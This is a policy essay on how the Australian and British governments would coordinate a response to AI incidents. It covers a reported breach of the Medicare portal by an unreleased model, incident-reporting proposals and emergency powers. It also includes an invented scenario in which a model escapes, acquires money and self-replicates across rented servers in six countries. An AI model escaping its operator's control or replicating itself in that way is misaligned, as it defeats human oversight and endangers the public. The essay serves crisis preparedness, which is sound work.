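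Cyber officials and the prime minister's department did most of the work that followed. The department ran the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence agency that also defends networks), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The terms of reference did not list NEMA, which would coordinate the response to a novel hazard. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government ordered departments in late September to check their outdated computer systems urgently. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Burke and the defence minister, Richard Marles, spoke at the November press conference where Anthony Albanese announced the government's response.

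That was a sensible group for a minor breach of a government website. But the first officials to hear of the incident had to judge whether it was more serious, and their procedures assumed a malicious hacker. PM&C, the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also wanted technical agencies to share information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator faster.

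A clearer reporting rule could make the first judgement easier. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, arguing with evidence that it poses no unacceptable danger. They would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the case, and a government agency could coordinate containment. Developers would only have to decide whether an event cast doubt on something they had told the government, not whether it counted as a cyber incident.

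Ortega's proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would have missed the unreleased model that entered the Medicare portal. Ortega accepts that developers could also write such cases for internal use, and the 2026 incidents suggest they should. Australia has agreed to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that this created no duty and set no start date.

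### Has Australia changed its framework?

The government had not added AI to the framework by August 2026, six months after Good Ancestors made its argument. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) was still using the September 2025 edition, which made only minor administrative updates. The government had promised in its national AI plan to consider how the framework should handle AI harms. In its November review, PM&C told the agencies that lead on each hazard to reassess their plans.

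The framework already defines a crisis to include "technology-caused" events, so it needs no new principle to cover AI. It also requires a comprehensive review every five years and after any significant or novel crisis. The Medicare breach was arguably novel, but it was so minor that officials could reasonably deny it was a crisis, and it would be unfortunate if a review had to wait for a worse incident.

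Australia added cyber incidents in much the same way. The Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) found that the government gave them their own entry after a review of crises showed that roles were unclear. The auditors judged the framework of September 2024 "largely appropriate", but they found several weaknesses in how the government had maintained it:

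- Earlier versions had not clearly defined roles, and the updates from 2020 to 2023 mostly recorded reorganisations of government.
- As of July 2024, departments had not updated 32 per cent of the published national plans in three years.
- NEMA's two national exercises each year concentrated on natural disasters, although since 2022 they had included complications such as mass power cuts.
- The reserve of public servants available for crises supplied generalists, while an earlier review had found a shortage of people qualified for crisis roles.

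The last two weaknesses matter most for AI. Officials can learn to work together in a cyclone exercise, but they won't learn whether a developer can shut down a model or whether anybody on duty would understand the developer's explanation. The auditors examined the framework and its upkeep, not how well it worked in a particular crisis. The two responsible agencies accepted all five of their recommendations, including one to run exercises for a wider range of hazards.

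### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster, according to The Strategist. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a national standards committee drafted a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. National guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response.

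Good Ancestors called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That slightly overstates China's preparation, because its general emergency plan mentions AI but doesn't set out a detailed response to an escaped model. The guide is also about AI services, so it probably suits a public chatbot better than a system that a company has never released. Still, the entry gives Chinese officials a reason to consider AI when they revise their plans and exercises. Australia could give its officials the same reason by adding one row for AI to its table.

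### The powers Britain lacks

Naming a leader achieves little if that person has no way to stop a dangerous system. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*. The report found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Gevao, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*) and described companies' voluntary commitments as "imperfect and fragile".

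The think tank wanted a new law that would let the government obtain information from AI companies in an emergency, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. TIME suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies might copy the approach.

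One objection is that Britain already has broad emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations must be urgently necessary, and they lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within a week. The government did not use these powers even for Covid-19. They might work against an AI system that had already cut off the electricity. But if a model had only escaped, lawyers might spend hours arguing about whether the threat was serious enough, and officials would have to draft rules for an industry they had never regulated in this way.

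Another objection is that the minister's powers would not extend abroad. A minister could order a company to block a model for British users, but the model would keep running in an American data centre. The powers would still have some effect, because Britain has data centres too and large companies want to keep doing business there. The right to information might be more useful than the power to block access, because a government that knows what a model is doing can at least warn hospitals and allies.

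Restricting a model could also cause an emergency. By 2026 many businesses and public bodies relied on AI, and a hospital that lost its AI scheduling system without warning might have to cancel operations. Ministers would need to know who depends on a model before restricting it, so officials should start collecting that information now.

The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the powers. A prime minister could restrict a popular AI service to silence criticism, or direct a developer to give the government's allies better access. Because a seizure of power is one of the pathways to catastrophe, Parliament should be wary of giving ministers an unlimited right to command AI companies. It could require a judge's approval within two days, make each order expire after a week, and have ministers report every order to a committee. With limits like these, the powers seem worth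 having, because the alternative is to depend on a company's cooperation when its interests may differ most from the public's.

### The first day of an escape

Suppose an American developer discovers an unreleased model running outside its own systems. The model has obtained money, opened ordinary customer accounts and rented servers in six countries, including Australia and Britain. Each copy rents more servers and installs more copies. The number of copies starts at 50 and doubles every three hours, reaching 12,800 after a day (50 × 2⁸). These figures are invented to illustrate the danger of delay. If officials took six hours to decide who was in charge, the number of copies would quadruple.

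The table shows who would decide under the arrangements of late 2026.

| Hour | Decision | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whom to tell | The developer chooses | The developer chooses |
| 1 | What kind of emergency this is | The prime minister's department, which can start a response and pick the first coordinating agency | The Cabinet Office, advising the prime minister |
| 2 | Who leads | The cyber security minister if it is a cyber incident; otherwise the emergency minister | The Cabinet Office, until the prime minister chooses a lead |
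| 4 | Whether to force a server company to close accounts | Possibly the home affairs minister | Nobody, without emergency regulations or a new law |
| 6 | Whether to act now or wait for other countries | The prime minister, if ministers disagree | The prime minister |
| 10 | What to tell the public | The lead minister, or the prime minister | The lead minister, or the prime minister |
| 18 | How to respond when copies disrupt hospitals | The cyber security minister leads; the health minister looks after hospitals | The Cabinet Office coordinates; the health department looks after hospitals |
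| 24 | Who takes over if the disruption becomes catastrophic | The prime minister, with NEMA coordinating | The prime minister, with the Cabinet Office coordinating |

At the start, neither government has a general legal right to hear from the developer. In Britain, the obvious contacts are AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre leads the country's defence against cyber threats, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. It grades incidents by severity, up to a "national cyber emergency". But the grades depend largely on the damage done, and this model has not yet damaged anything, so the incident could get a low grade while the model is still fairly easy to contain.

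In Australia, the most uncertain step is classifying the emergency. The model rented the servers, so nobody has broken into them. If officials still call it a cyber incident, Burke leads with an experienced coordinator and a plan written for a different problem, but if they call it novel, the emergency minister leads with no plan. NEMA could quickly bring agencies, states and companies together through its National Coordination Mechanism, but it might not know whom to call at the developer.

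In Britain, the reorganisation of July 2026 moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, so the crisis staff there would have AI expertise in their own department. It is less clear which minister below Andy Burnham would take the chair. Louise Haigh runs the department, Kanishka Narayan is the AI minister and Dan Jarvis is the security minister, so each has a reasonable claim. The Cabinet Office's list of lead departments, updated in November 2026, may settle this if it now has an entry for AI.

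By the fourth hour, most large server companies would probably have closed the accounts voluntarily, because few want an escaped AI system as a customer. But a small company might not answer, or might insist on a legal order. Australia's critical infrastructure law lets the home affairs minister direct some owners and operators. In *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), Good Ancestors supported plans to make that power easier to use. It had also warned that the law does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk, so a small server company might fall outside it.

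As introduced, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the secretary of state direct regulated data centres when national security is at risk. The technology secretary was meant to use this power, but that post no longer exists, so the prime minister will need to specify which secretary of state holds the power once the bill passes.

The decision at the sixth hour is the hardest. If Britain closes its accounts first, the remaining copies may notice and move somewhere less cooperative. If every country acts at once, fewer copies will escape, but getting six governments to agree takes time, and the copies keep multiplying. AISI might also want to preserve one copy in isolation to study how it got out, while cyber officials might want to delete them all. In Australia the lead minister can't overrule a home affairs minister who wants to use a legal power immediately, so the disagreement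 would have to go to Albanese. In Britain it would go to Burnham, who could take it to COBR or to his new cabinet committee on AI. The government should decide in advance whether COBR or the committee handles emergencies.

Chatham House, the international affairs think tank, argues for preparing crisis protocols that institutions can activate without waiting for states to agree. It suggests that the United Nations' digital technology office could write some for AI incidents that cross borders. A UN office is unlikely to coordinate anything within six hours, but it could decide beforehand who should be called and in what order. On the day, the cyber agencies and AI testing institutes of allied countries would probably do most of the coordinating.

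By the tenth hour, journalists will have heard about the escape, and people will want to know whether to disconnect their computers. Somebody could use AI to fake an official instruction. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found people already using AI tools after terrorist attacks to spread false information and incite violence, and that the researchers wanted the British government to have a crisis strategy for this. The government's spokesperson should therefore be someone familiar who uses a channel the public already trusts, which is an argument for choosing the prime minister.

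When the copies begin to disrupt hospitals, the event clearly fits Australia's cyber definition. The framework allows a new agency to take over coordination as a crisis changes, so Home Affairs could replace NEMA at the eighteenth hour, just as people start to get hurt. It would usually be better to leave the first team in charge and add the cyber experts, unless that team is failing.

Both governments could remove most of this uncertainty with one written rule. If an AI system acts outside its operator's control, a named minister would lead for the first 24 hours, even if the event looks like another kind of emergency. A named deputy would lead if the minister couldn't be reached. The AI minister, if not chosen to lead, would supply the experts and deal with the developer. Officials could then test the rule by calling everyone it names, without warning, on a Sunday night.
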